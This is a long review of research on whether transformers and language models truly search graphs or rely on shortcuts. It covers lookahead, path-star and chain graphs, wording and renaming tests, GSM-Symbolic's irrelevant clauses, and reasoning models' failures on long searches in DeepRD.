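Masked diffusion models can fill in missing parts of a text in any order, so they can start at the goal. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), the standard version reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms. However, only filling in the path from back to front gave a reliable training signal, and some runs never learned that order. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes the same imbalance between the two directions. To write the first node, a left-to-right model must find the goal, identify its arm and trace that arm back to the centre.

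### Lookahead

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* gives a measure of how hard the first step is. Lookahead is the number of breadth-first search rounds needed to know which first step leads to the goal, given that some path does. The edges have a direction, and each round also shows whether any edges lead on from the nodes it finds. Take this graph, with start 1 and goal 5:

(1,2) (2,3) (3,4) (4,5) (1,6) (6,7)

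The first round finds nodes 2 and 6, both of which have outgoing edges. The second round finds nodes 3 and 7, and node 7 is a dead end, so the goal must lie beyond node 2. The lookahead is therefore 2, although the goal is four edges away. If the other branch continued through nodes 8 and 9, neither branch would end before the search reached the goal, and the lookahead would be 4. The paper's formula takes the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other branch, whichever is smaller, which gives 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

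Without the edges (1,6) and (6,7), the graph is a chain. The first round finds only node 2, and there is no alternative to rule out. The lookahead is 1, and it would still be 1 if the goal were 40 edges away. (The formula doesn't cover this case, since there is no other branch to measure.)

The chain questions of 2023 therefore had the lowest possible lookahead, however long the chains were. A model that writes out the path can follow a chain by looking up one edge at a time, so a need to plan ahead can't explain its failures. A model that answers yes or no immediately has a harder task, because it must cover the whole distance before answering to determine whether a path exists.

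In a path-star graph, the lookahead equals the length of the arms. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) varies this length to control difficulty in a test of planning without written steps. Longer arms require more planning, and because the arms are equally long, they offer no local cue.

### Training data with longer lookaheads

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained six-layer transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal, in graphs of up to 41 nodes. Each model saw 883 million examples from one of three generators:

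- **Random graphs.** Most have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur. The model did poorly on longer lookaheads, even on values such as 5 that do occur in its training data.
- **Star graphs.** The model did reasonably well on the balanced graphs below but less well on random ones.
- **Balanced graphs.** Every lookahead up to 20 is equally common. The model was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

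When the balanced training graphs stopped at a lookahead of 12, the model still managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

The balanced generator also removes degree cues. It starts with a path to the goal and adds other branches that are at least as long. At that stage, the start has no incoming edges and every other node has exactly one. The generator then adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra nodes with up to three incoming and three outgoing edges. It tends to attach the extra nodes to nodes that already have many edges, so a few nodes end up with high degrees. Finally, it renumbers all the nodes at random.

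The researchers did not train a model on graphs with the same lookaheads and the degree cues left in, so the experiment does not show how much the cues would have mattered. The improvement may come mostly from the longer lookaheads.

In eight-layer models, with 14 training runs per graph size, the share of runs that learned the task also fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not reliably need less training. Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier. Three layers could then learn it at every graph size tested, although larger graphs remained harder. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer model learns this search, but their proof fixes the first layer in advance and uses a specially symmetric set of training examples, so it doesn't contradict these difficulties.

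### Grids and chains stored in the weights

In the experiments so far, each question comes with its own graph or rules. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) instead trained each four-layer model on a single directed graph, without ever giving it a list of the edges. Each example consisted of two node names and a yes-or-no answer. Nearly every possible pair was in the training data, so all nodes appeared about equally often and their frequency could not be a cue.

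The models learned grids well. In a two-dimensional grid whose edges lead right or up, one node can reach another exactly when neither coordinate of the second is smaller. A model that gives each node suitable coordinates can therefore answer by comparing them. Graphs made of separate chains were often harder. The connected pairs in this table are calculated from the graph sizes, and the accuracies are approximate:

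| Graph | Connected pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid | 2,925 | near 100% |
| 10 chains of 5 nodes | 100 | 60% |
| 10 chains of 10 nodes | 450 | 80% |
| 5 chains of 20 nodes | 950 | near 100% |
| 10 chains of 20 nodes | 1,900 | near 100% |

The low scores are worse than they appear because always answering "no" would score at least 67%, since at least two-thirds of the held-out pairs are unconnected. The published pseudocode implies that this strategy would score 83%, which is higher than the models scored on ten chains of five or ten nodes each.

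Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because no simple low-dimensional set of coordinates fits them. They show that one coordinate is not enough for the chains A→B→C and D→E→F. However, two coordinates are enough. If A, B and C are at (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6), and D, E and F are at (4,1), (5,2) and (6,3), the comparison rule gives the right answer for every pair. Two coordinates also work for any number of chains, so by this measure separate chains are no more complex than a two-dimensional grid.

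Their other explanation, that short chains provide too few connected examples, fits the table better. Ten chains of five nodes have only 60 pairs more than one edge apart, and the test set removes at least 20 of them from the training data. Performance on the chains improved with larger graphs but not with larger models.

Comparing coordinates always gives the right answer on a grid, so it would not be a shortcut in the sense used here. But a model that learned this method would have learned only about that one graph. Roy and Saparov did not examine their models' internals, so the idea that the models use coordinates remains a hypothesis.

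### Arithmetic in a shuffled order

Models can also learn shortcuts in arithmetic. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short calculations such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the value of c without writing any steps. All results are remainders after division by 23, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

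When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model got every new problem of up to five steps right, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never seen problems that long. When the order was shuffled in training, it got only about 40% of five-step problems right. These are its five-step scores in the original order, by the number of steps that subtract a variable:

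| Steps that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

This pattern suggests that the model adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them. In the example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer, 9, and the order of the steps makes no difference. If the second step is b = 3 − a, the same rule gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the right answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23.

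All the problems in the table have five steps, so their length can't explain the drop. Rarity can't explain most of it either. Given how Lin and colleagues generated the data, about 42% of five-step problems subtract exactly one variable, yet the model failed on 80% of those. The model trained on ordered steps handled subtracting variables well, so the operation itself was not too hard. Problems that subtract a variable in all four later steps are rare, at about 0.4%. On those, a larger model already trained on ordinary text improved from 5% to about 25% and then 47% as the training data grew.

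Commercial models of 2024 showed a similar pattern when they had to answer without written steps. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions than on these three-step problems. Lin and colleagues conclude that the commercial models probably use the same shortcut. That conclusion is less certain than the one about their own model, whose training data they knew.

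### What made the difference

In several of these studies, the same architecture failed in one setting and succeeded in another:

| Task | Poor result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Path-star graphs | Writing the path from the start | Writing it from the goal |
| Search | Training on random graphs | Training with all lookaheads equally common |
| Separate chains | Ten chains of 5 nodes | Ten chains of 20 nodes |
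| Arithmetic | Steps in shuffled order | Steps always in order |

In the path-star and arithmetic tasks, the better order let the model find each step from the one before it. This made the procedure easier to learn, but it also made the task easier. A model that can calculate in a fixed order has not shown that it can find the right order itself. In the other two tasks, the successful models had many more examples that the easy rules could not solve.

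None of these four changes removed one cue and left everything else alone. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they balanced the number of rules, but their gain of 11 points was much smaller than the others. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, a model can fail to learn a procedure because the training data rarely require it or because they make it hard to discover, and removing a known cue does not solve either problem.

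### Looking inside the models

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reconstructed a complete search procedure from trained models. The researchers altered individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. In these models, each node stores the set of nodes it can reach, and the layers merge these sets. If the model has stored that node 1 reaches node 3 and that node 3 reaches node 5, it adds node 5 to the set for node 1. Each layer can double how far the sets reach. The researchers checked 2,000 inputs and say that this procedure explains almost all examples for the trained models. The same analysis did not find the procedure in an untrained model.

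This is strong evidence that the models search, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't rule out that they also use a cue. The researchers' method keeps only the operations that merge paths or copy from nodes connected to the start or the goal, so it would have missed a degree-counting rule used alongside the search.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on a slightly different problem into the original run and measures how much the model's score for the right answer drops. In the model trained on ordered steps, the important values appeared at the end of each step and in progressively deeper layers, as one would expect from step-by-step calculation. When the researchers blocked the model's access to anything before the current step, it could no longer solve the problems.

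When the steps were shuffled, patching showed that the answer depended on the numbers and hardly at all on the variables between them, unless a step subtracted a variable. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a shortcut inside a model produces its answers. However, Lin and colleagues inspected the larger, pretrained model because the one trained from scratch was too inaccurate. The pretrained model solved 97% of ordered five-step problems with three subtracted variables, while the other solved 5%, so the two may work differently.

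In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to sort the nodes of real networks into categories, and examined where it directed its attention. The attention between nodes did not follow the structure of the graph and depended heavily on the nodes' positions in the text. Attention patterns alone don't show what caused an answer, but Guan and colleagues also measured accuracy after scrambling the links. It stayed at about 79% on a network of Wikipedia articles and 84% on one of medical papers, but fell from 45% to 40% on a network of Amazon products. Where accuracy did not change, the model was hardly using the scrambled links. It may not have needed them, because a node's own content can be enough to tell its category, whereas connectivity can never be determined from the nodes' content alone.

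## Language models on altered versions of structured problems

Researchers have run both invariance tests and sensitivity tests on large language models. Invariance tests change only the surface of a structured problem, for example by renaming the nodes of a graph. Sensitivity tests, such as contrast sets, change the structure and keep most of the surface.

Results from tests of this kind usually show that a model's accuracy depends on the surface form of the problem. That alone doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut, and only a few tests include a check of which problems a particular shortcut would be predicted to get wrong. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

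### The same graph in different words

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, introduced NLGift, a set of 37,000 problems that tests whether a model that learns one kind of graph problem gets better at other kinds. (The group includes all six people who created NLGraph and is not the group that created SimpleLogic.) They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 500 solved problems at a time and tested them on 500 others.

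Their first test changes only the wording. It uses four formats from *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023): a sentence for each edge, a list of each node's neighbours, arrows between letters, and friendships between named people. These are Llama 2's connectivity scores, in per cent:

| Fine-tuned on | Edge sentences | Neighbour lists | Letters | Friendships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
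| Edge sentences | 67.2 | 66.0 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Neighbour lists | 66.2 | 72.8 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| Letters | 48.2 | 48.4 | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| Friendships | 50.0 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Nothing | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The first two formats number the nodes, and the other two use letters or names. Llama 2's gains carried over between the two numbered formats but almost never from numbers to names or back.

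Whatever Llama 2 learned was therefore tied to the kind of label, but this doesn't identify a shortcut. Mention counting should carry over between the four formats, because a node with more edges has more mentions in all of them. A proper search should carry over too.

GPT-3.5-turbo did much better. It started at about 75%, rose to between 92% and 96% in the format it was trained on, and scored between 77% and 93% in the other formats.

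Zhang and colleagues set two standards for success. The lower one is a statistically significant gain over the model without fine-tuning. The higher one is recovering at least 80% of the gain that training on the tested format itself would bring:

recovery = (score after training on another format − original score) / (score after training on the tested format − original score)

For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's score on friendships rose from 73.6% to 82.6% after training on edge sentences and to 95.0% after training on friendships. Training on edge sentences therefore recovered 9.0 of the 21.4 points gained by training on friendships, or 42%. Across both models and two tasks, 33 of the 48 format combinations met the lower standard and 10 met the higher one.

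One attempted remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On shortest-path problems with graphs of different sizes, it raised Llama 2's average recovery from 0.89 to 1.68, but accuracy fell from 48.9% to 4.7%. Recovery is a ratio, so it can mislead by rising simply because the gain it divides by has shrunk.

### New sizes, generators and tasks

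NLGift's structural tests covered finding shortest paths and topological sorting (ordering items so that each comes after those it depends on). Training on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes recovered only 6% to 60% of the possible gain on graphs of 11 to 25 nodes. Larger graphs also take more steps to solve, so mistakes in individual steps may partly explain the shortfall.

Changing the random-graph generator mattered less. Zhang and colleagues compared Erdős–Rényi graphs with Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have very many edges, and graphs with few triangles with graphs with many. Ten of these 16 comparisons met the higher standard. A rule that depended on the usual spread of degrees might well have failed here, but the test did not include connectivity, so the result doesn't show whether models count degrees on that task.

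Models trained on one task and tested on another never met the higher standard, and in 9 of 24 cases the training lowered their score. Llama 2's score on topological sorting fell from 14.8% to 3.8% after training on connectivity. Connectivity was a partial exception, since GPT-3.5-turbo's score on it rose from 73.8% to 89.0% after training on topological sorting and also rose after training on the other two tasks. The model may have searched the graphs better, but a weaker bias towards one answer can also raise scores on yes/no questions.

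Finally, Zhang and colleagues moved from synthetic graphs to questions with a hidden graph, such as multi-hop questions and planning everyday activities. Fine-tuning significantly improved performance in 6% of the settings and harmed it in 69%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly reproduce patterns. The results cast doubt on the value of the training, but they are weaker evidence for that conclusion, because training on a narrow task can damage unrelated abilities whatever method the model learned.

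### How the text lists the graph

The two numbered formats contain the same graph, but to find a node's neighbours, a model has to search the whole edge list, while a neighbour list has them all on one line. In a test by Fatemi and colleagues, Google's PaLM 62B correctly named all of a node's neighbours 19.8% of the time with edge lists and 53.8% with neighbour lists.

Dai and colleagues found a similar advantage for neighbour lists on connectivity. On graphs of about 30 nodes, GPT-4 gave a valid path for 76% of pairs five edges apart with neighbour lists and 58% with edge lists. But on graphs of about ten nodes, it recognised 53% of the pairs in separate components with neighbour lists and 69% with edge lists. They suggest that the model uses different strategies for the two formats. A greater tendency to answer yes with neighbour lists would explain the second result, but not the higher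 rate of valid paths in the first.

They also asked GPT-4 to convert edge lists into neighbour lists, which requires no search. On graphs with about 20 nodes and 110 edges, its neighbour lists were completely correct only half the time. The error rate per edge may still be low, since a model that copied each edge correctly 99.4% of the time, with independent errors, would also get half of these graphs completely right. But even one missing edge can break a long path, so some wrong answers about connectivity probably come from copying errors.

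### New names for the nodes

Renaming the nodes leaves the edges, the path lengths and the mention counts unchanged. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4 graphs of about ten nodes with three kinds of name. Accuracy on connected pairs stayed between 94% and 100%. On pairs in separate components, it was:

| Node names | Edge list | Neighbour list |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order | 69% | 53% |
| Random numbers up to 10,000 | 59% | 41% |
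| Random strings of five characters | 55% | 43% |

With 200 questions in each cell, a gap of ten points or more is unlikely to be chance. A model that only counted mentions would do equally well with any names, so something else caused the extra errors. Dai and colleagues suspect that ordered numbers help because the model memorized similar graphs during training. Random names also make the text longer and harder to copy. Separating these explanations would require testing names that are equally long but differ in how common they are.

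### Cycles in paths and complete graphs

A test can also change the structure while keeping the question's wording. Fatemi and colleagues asked PaLM 62B whether graphs of seven kinds contained a cycle, a route that returns to its start without reusing an edge. The model's accuracy was 91.7% on complete graphs, where every pair of nodes shares an edge, and 5.9% on path graphs, which are chains. The researchers attribute this gap to a strong prior towards cycles, meaning the model tends to assume a cycle is present.

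Complete graphs of three or more nodes always contain a cycle. Chains never do, and neither do stars, in which all edges lead to one central node. The published accuracies therefore give the share of graphs for which the model said there was a cycle:

| Graph | Right answer | Without examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | cycle | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Chain | no cycle | 94.1% | 80.3% |
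| Star | no cycle | 91.9% | 78.7% |

PaLM 62B gave slightly fewer "cycle" answers for complete graphs than for chains, whereas the plausible shortcut of reporting a cycle whenever the list has many edges would produce far more. The results fit a response bias that hardly depended on the graph. Worked examples made the model answer "cycle" less often for every kind of graph, which raised its accuracy on chains to 19.7% but lowered its accuracy on complete graphs.

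The bias also depended on the question. When asked whether two nodes shared an edge, the same model was right on only 19.8% of complete graphs, where the answer is always yes. Researchers therefore can't use a model's bias measured on one task to correct its scores on another.

### Familiar words and facts

How often a word appears in the training text can act as a cue, as can how often a name appears in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo in their four formats with how often typical words from each format appear in Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens. Accuracy was generally higher in formats whose typical words were more common. But with only four formats, even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance once in 24 times, and the formats also differ in more than word frequency.

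*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) states its predictions much more precisely. It examines whether one statement implies another and describes two biases:

- **Attestation bias.** The model relies too heavily on its memory of whether the second statement is true. It may then accept a well-known fact as a conclusion even when the first statement has nothing to do with it.
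- **Relative frequency bias.** The model compares how common the key words are in ordinary text. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so going from the rarer word to the more common one is often a valid inference. Sprinting implies running, for example, but running doesn't imply sprinting.

The frequency rule should fail when the specific word is more common than the general one. "Dog" is more common than "mammal", so a model following the rule would reject the inference from "she has a dog" to "she has a mammal". The researchers labelled each question by whether the right answer agreed with the rule, independently of any model's answers. They report large effects of both memory and word frequency in three major model families.

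Multi-hop questions can also be chosen to separate reasoning from shortcuts. A model asked for the country where a novel's author was born can answer without identifying the author if the novel and the country often appear together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes SOCRATES, a dataset that excludes questions whose subject and answer appear together in this way.

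On the remaining questions, the models' success at combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step was low overall and varied greatly with the type of question. They did far better when they wrote out the step, so most of the failures can't be explained by the models not knowing the facts. The researchers didn't test questions with three facts because they expected success to fall towards zero. The results show that the models had trouble without this cue. Measuring how much they use the cue when it is available would require a comparison with similar questions that still contain it.

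A test by Dai and colleagues suggests how familiar names might affect connectivity. They took graphs from WordNet, a database of English words in which "wig", for instance, leads to "hairpiece" and then to "attire". GPT-4 received each graph as an edge list with one-way edges, either with the words themselves or with meaningless ID numbers:

| Question type | GPT-4's answer | ID numbers | Words |
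|---|---|---|---|
| One edge apart | Yes, with a valid path | 64% | 97% |
| Five or more edges apart | Yes | 65% | 92% |
| Five or more edges apart | Yes, with a valid path | 0% | 5% |
| A path only in the opposite direction | Yes (wrong) | 82% | 92% |

Dai and colleagues say that meaningful names improve performance. This looks right for neighbours, since GPT-4 gave many more valid paths. But for distant pairs, nearly all the extra yes answers came without a valid path, and wrong yes answers also became more common. Overall accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 72.6%. GPT-4 may have answered yes because the words in these graphs are related in meaning. A fair test would need familiar words with no path between them in either direction.

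### New numbers in old word problems

The best-known tests of this kind use arithmetic. GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and models may have seen its test questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. It tested 25 models on 50 versions of each question, arranged as 50 test sets of 100 questions.

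Changing only the names left average scores close to those on the original questions, while changing the numbers lowered them further. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, since a new name doesn't change the answer but a new number usually does. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention, as one explanation, that test questions may have been in the training data. They also suggest that the models match questions to similar ones from their training instead of reasoning formally.

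GSM-Symbolic reports that scores varied widely between its 50 sets of questions. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model gets 85% of questions right and its errors are independent, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The expected gap between the best and worst of 50 sets is then about 16 points, or somewhat less if some templates are easy in every version. The spread is therefore no evidence of unusual sensitivity to names or numbers.

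The drop in scores from the original questions to their variants is better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the centre of the scores on the variants. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if these happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would show a drop.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov used the paper as a case study in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, which argues that evaluations without basic statistics lead to overconfident conclusions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 models with a form of logistic regression that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Eight models, tested individually, showed a significant difference between the original and altered questions. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual 5% threshold,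 so some of these effects are probably real. For the other 12, the evidence is too weak to show a difference in either direction.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer. One asks for the cost of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after 10 minutes. A harder version lowers the rate again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the hardest also takes 25% off bills over $10. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time. They regard this as a sign of pattern matching, because the number of steps increases only linearly.

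In this example, the first version takes four operations (one subtraction, two multiplications and one addition) and the second takes seven, so slips could account for at least part of the decline. The paper notes that one clause need not add exactly one step.

MGSM-Pro, a multilingual successor to *GSM-Symbolic*, has five versions of each question in nine languages, with different names, digits and irrelevant details. According to Mila, a research institute in Quebec, scores in many languages with little training text fell sharply when the digits changed. A shortcut is one possible cause, but a model may also make more mistakes of every kind in such languages.

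### One irrelevant number

*GSM-Symbolic* also tests models on problems with an added clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

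This error is more informative than a wrong yes or no because a random slip could produce almost any number, while using every number in the question gives exactly 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turned such clauses into operations. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause didn't fix this for most of them.

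A more charitable explanation is that a model may infer that the small kiwis shouldn't count, because people seldom mention a detail for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tested this idea on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant and kept 117 of the questions.

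On the full set, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 questions, it was between 0 and 2 points for every model and could have been due to chance. GPT-4o also passed the filtered test, so the smaller drop came from the choice of questions, not from progress since 2024. The sample is too small to rule out a drop of three or four points, but it does rule out a 30-point drop.

The filter may have been too strict, though. It removed one clause giving an item's price "last month" (€12) and another giving a bag's weight "last season", both of which a careful reader would ignore. Language models did the filtering, and they may have marked a clause as ambiguous because it tends to mislead language models. In that case, the filter removed the questions on which the shortcut fails. The two models that checked the clauses also disagreed often, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. Human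 judgements of the same clauses would help determine how much of the original drop came from reasonable readings of odd questions.

### Varying the mentions

Renaming nodes, rewording edges and adding irrelevant clauses all test whether a model is robust, but they don't vary how often the text mentions the two nodes in a connectivity question. They therefore can't measure how much a model relies on counting those mentions. A model can fail all of these tests without counting mentions, and one that does nothing but count them can still pass the renaming test.

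In the closest thing to a direct test, Dai and colleagues varied the density of graphs with 16 to 36 nodes. Accuracy on neighbouring pairs stayed very high at every density. Accuracy on pairs four or five edges apart was high only in the sparser graphs and dropped markedly when about 38% of all possible edges were present. Denser graphs have more mentions per node, so a model that counted mentions would answer yes more often and be more accurate on these connected pairs.

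The drop instead suggests that models lose track of the path in a longer list. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two nodes five edges apart in such a dense graph can't share any neighbours and may well have fewer edges than the other nodes.

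## Reasoning models on connectivity problems in 2025 and 2026

Most of the language models in the tests so far date from 2023 and 2024. Companies have since released reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before they answer. These models have beaten the 2023 scores on NLGraph's ordinary questions. The versions researchers have tested still failed on much longer searches, but their errors there look more like missed edges and abandoned searches than mention counting.

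### NLGraph's hard questions

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer models on NLGraph's hard connectivity questions. The models had to write out the whole path, whereas in 2023 text-davinci-003 only had to answer yes or no.

| Model | Reasoning model | Required answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, best prompting method | no | yes or no | 83% |
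| GPT-4o | no | full path | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | no | full path | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | full path | 96% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | yes | full path | 99% |

The old and new scores may not cover exactly the same questions. Rameshkumar and colleagues count 7,770 graphs in the hard category, while the standard version of NLGraph has 680 hard connectivity questions. They also say that a path always exists in their evaluation. If that applies here too, the scores don't measure how often the models would invent a path between two unconnected nodes. But neither mention counts nor a habit of saying yes can produce a valid path, so the two reasoning models must have followed edges.

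They did not have to follow them far. In a random graph with N nodes and edge probability p, the average distance between two nodes is about

(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + ½

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. NLGraph's hard graphs have at least 26 nodes and an edge probability of at least 0.3, which gives 2.681/2.054 + 0.5, or about 1.8 edges. The larger and denser graphs in the set have even shorter distances. Lookahead, the number of search rounds needed to know the first step, can't exceed the distance to the goal, so on average it is at most 1.8 as well.

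The formula is based on unedited random graphs, but it matches the count by Dai and colleagues, who found that nearly all of NLGraph's connected pairs are one or two edges apart. A score of 99% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles longer searches.

### Lookaheads up to 800

To test longer searches, Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which has 2,220 examples based on directed graphs. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 outgoing edges, and only one of these branches leads to the goal. The other branches are about as long, so a model can't rule them out early. Lookaheads range from 2 to 800, with ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and number of branches. The generator numbers the nodes at random and checks that exactly one path leads to the goal.

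R1 and o3-mini kept their accuracy at longer lookaheads than GPT-4o and V3 did, but all four models eventually fell to zero. For the reasoning models, the drop came at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and earlier with more branches. The researchers could afford to run OpenAI's larger o3 model on only a small part of the dataset. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved one of the ten graphs in each two-branch setting and none with more branches.

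These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the results say nothing about how far a current model would get.

It is also unclear whether the models failed because they had to plan ahead. The edge list and the path the model has to write both grow with the lookahead, and a graph with 16 branches and a lookahead of 300 has at least 4,801 nodes. A model that finds each next edge correctly 99.5% of the time would complete only 37% of paths with 200 edges and 2% of those with 800. The success rate per edge probably also falls as the edge list gets longer, which would make the drop steeper.

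Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the models fail on problems more complex than those typical of their training. That may be right, but they had no access to any of the models' training data. They also measured lookahead in real networks and found that, for most pairs of nodes, it is well within the range where the reasoning models succeeded. In one large knowledge graph, the 99th percentile of lookahead is 100.

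The dataset also presents the same graphs as logic problems. Nodes become invented adjectives, edges become sentences such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model only has to give the next step of a proof. On these problems, the accuracy of R1 and o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It then stayed near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, which is what random guessing would produce. If the models relied on a surface cue at that point, it did not help them choose the right branch.

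### Chains in walking order

DeepRD also contains graphs that consist of a single chain, with 2 to 1,536 edges, the closest these studies come to rerunning the 2023 chain test by length. The lookahead is always 1, so the model has nothing to plan, and a model that answered "not connected" because nodes were mentioned few times would fail at any length.

The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped on very long chains. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed each chain's edges in order from start to goal instead of shuffling them, all the models reached nearly perfect accuracy.

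The two versions contain the same edges, so several explanations for the failures on shuffled chains drop out:

- **Mention counts.** Every node appears equally often in both versions.
- **Path length.** The correct path has the same number of edges in both versions.
- **Prompt length.** Both prompts are about equally long.
- **Output limits.** The model has to write the same answer in both versions, and it managed to do so when the edges were in order.

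The remaining work is to find the next edge in a shuffled list, hundreds of times in a row. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their reasoning ability, not by the number of tokens they can use. They are right about tokens for these chains, but their claim about reasoning ability is less certain, because a model can answer the ordered version by copying the list from top to bottom. The comparison shows that looking up edges in a shuffled list is difficult, but it does not test any other kind of reasoning.

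### Invented and missing edges

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured how often an answer contained an edge that was not in the graph. On graphs with several branches, this rate exceeded 50% in some settings but was much lower for the reasoning models. The rate was high at short lookaheads, fell to almost zero at medium ones and rose again at the longest. On chains, it stayed near zero up to a moderate length and then rose sharply.

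A model can have a low rate of invented edges and still do badly. If it answers "no path", which is always wrong in DeepRD, it writes no edges and so can't invent any. Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute the fall in the rate as lookahead grew to such answers and to incomplete paths.

They then read R1's written reasoning for two sets of 20 failures at lookaheads of 300 or more. One response can contain several types of error:

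| Error in R1's reasoning | R1 answered "no path" | R1 gave a wrong path |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an edge partway along | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Missed a branch at the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invented an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In one case, R1 was searching for an edge from node 860 and wrongly rejected (860, 227) as not listed. After such a mistake, R1 usually continued correctly along the wrong branch until that branch ended. Anyone can check these errors against the edge list. They look like slips in a search that otherwise uses the graph's structure.

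The reasoning models rarely reached their output limit. Their outputs got shorter as the lookahead grew, although the problems required more work. This could be because the models dropped the correct branch early and had little left to explore, or because they abandoned the search.

### Larger graphs and longer names

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GrAlgoBench, a set of 2,700 problems on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes. The graphs are subgraphs of real networks, such as flight routes, city streets and links between Wikipedia articles. None of the nine tasks is plain connectivity. The closest is Distance-k, in which the model must count the nodes within k edges of a given node, which requires k rounds of breadth-first search.

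Most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. These are the scores of three models on the group of tasks that includes Distance-k, based on a majority vote over several answers:

| Nodes | Qwen3-235B, thinking version | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–50 | 96% | 78% | 69% |
| 51–80 | 89% | 56% | 51% |
| 81–120 | 52% | 41% | 21% |
| 121–160 | 28% | 19% | 9% |

The answers are numbers or node names, so a preference for yes or no can't have caused this decline. But larger graphs take both more steps to solve and more text to describe. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues took graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names, so that the prompt grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On the task of finding the triangle of nodes with the largest total weight, R1's accuracy fell from 100% to 22%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 68% to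 10%.

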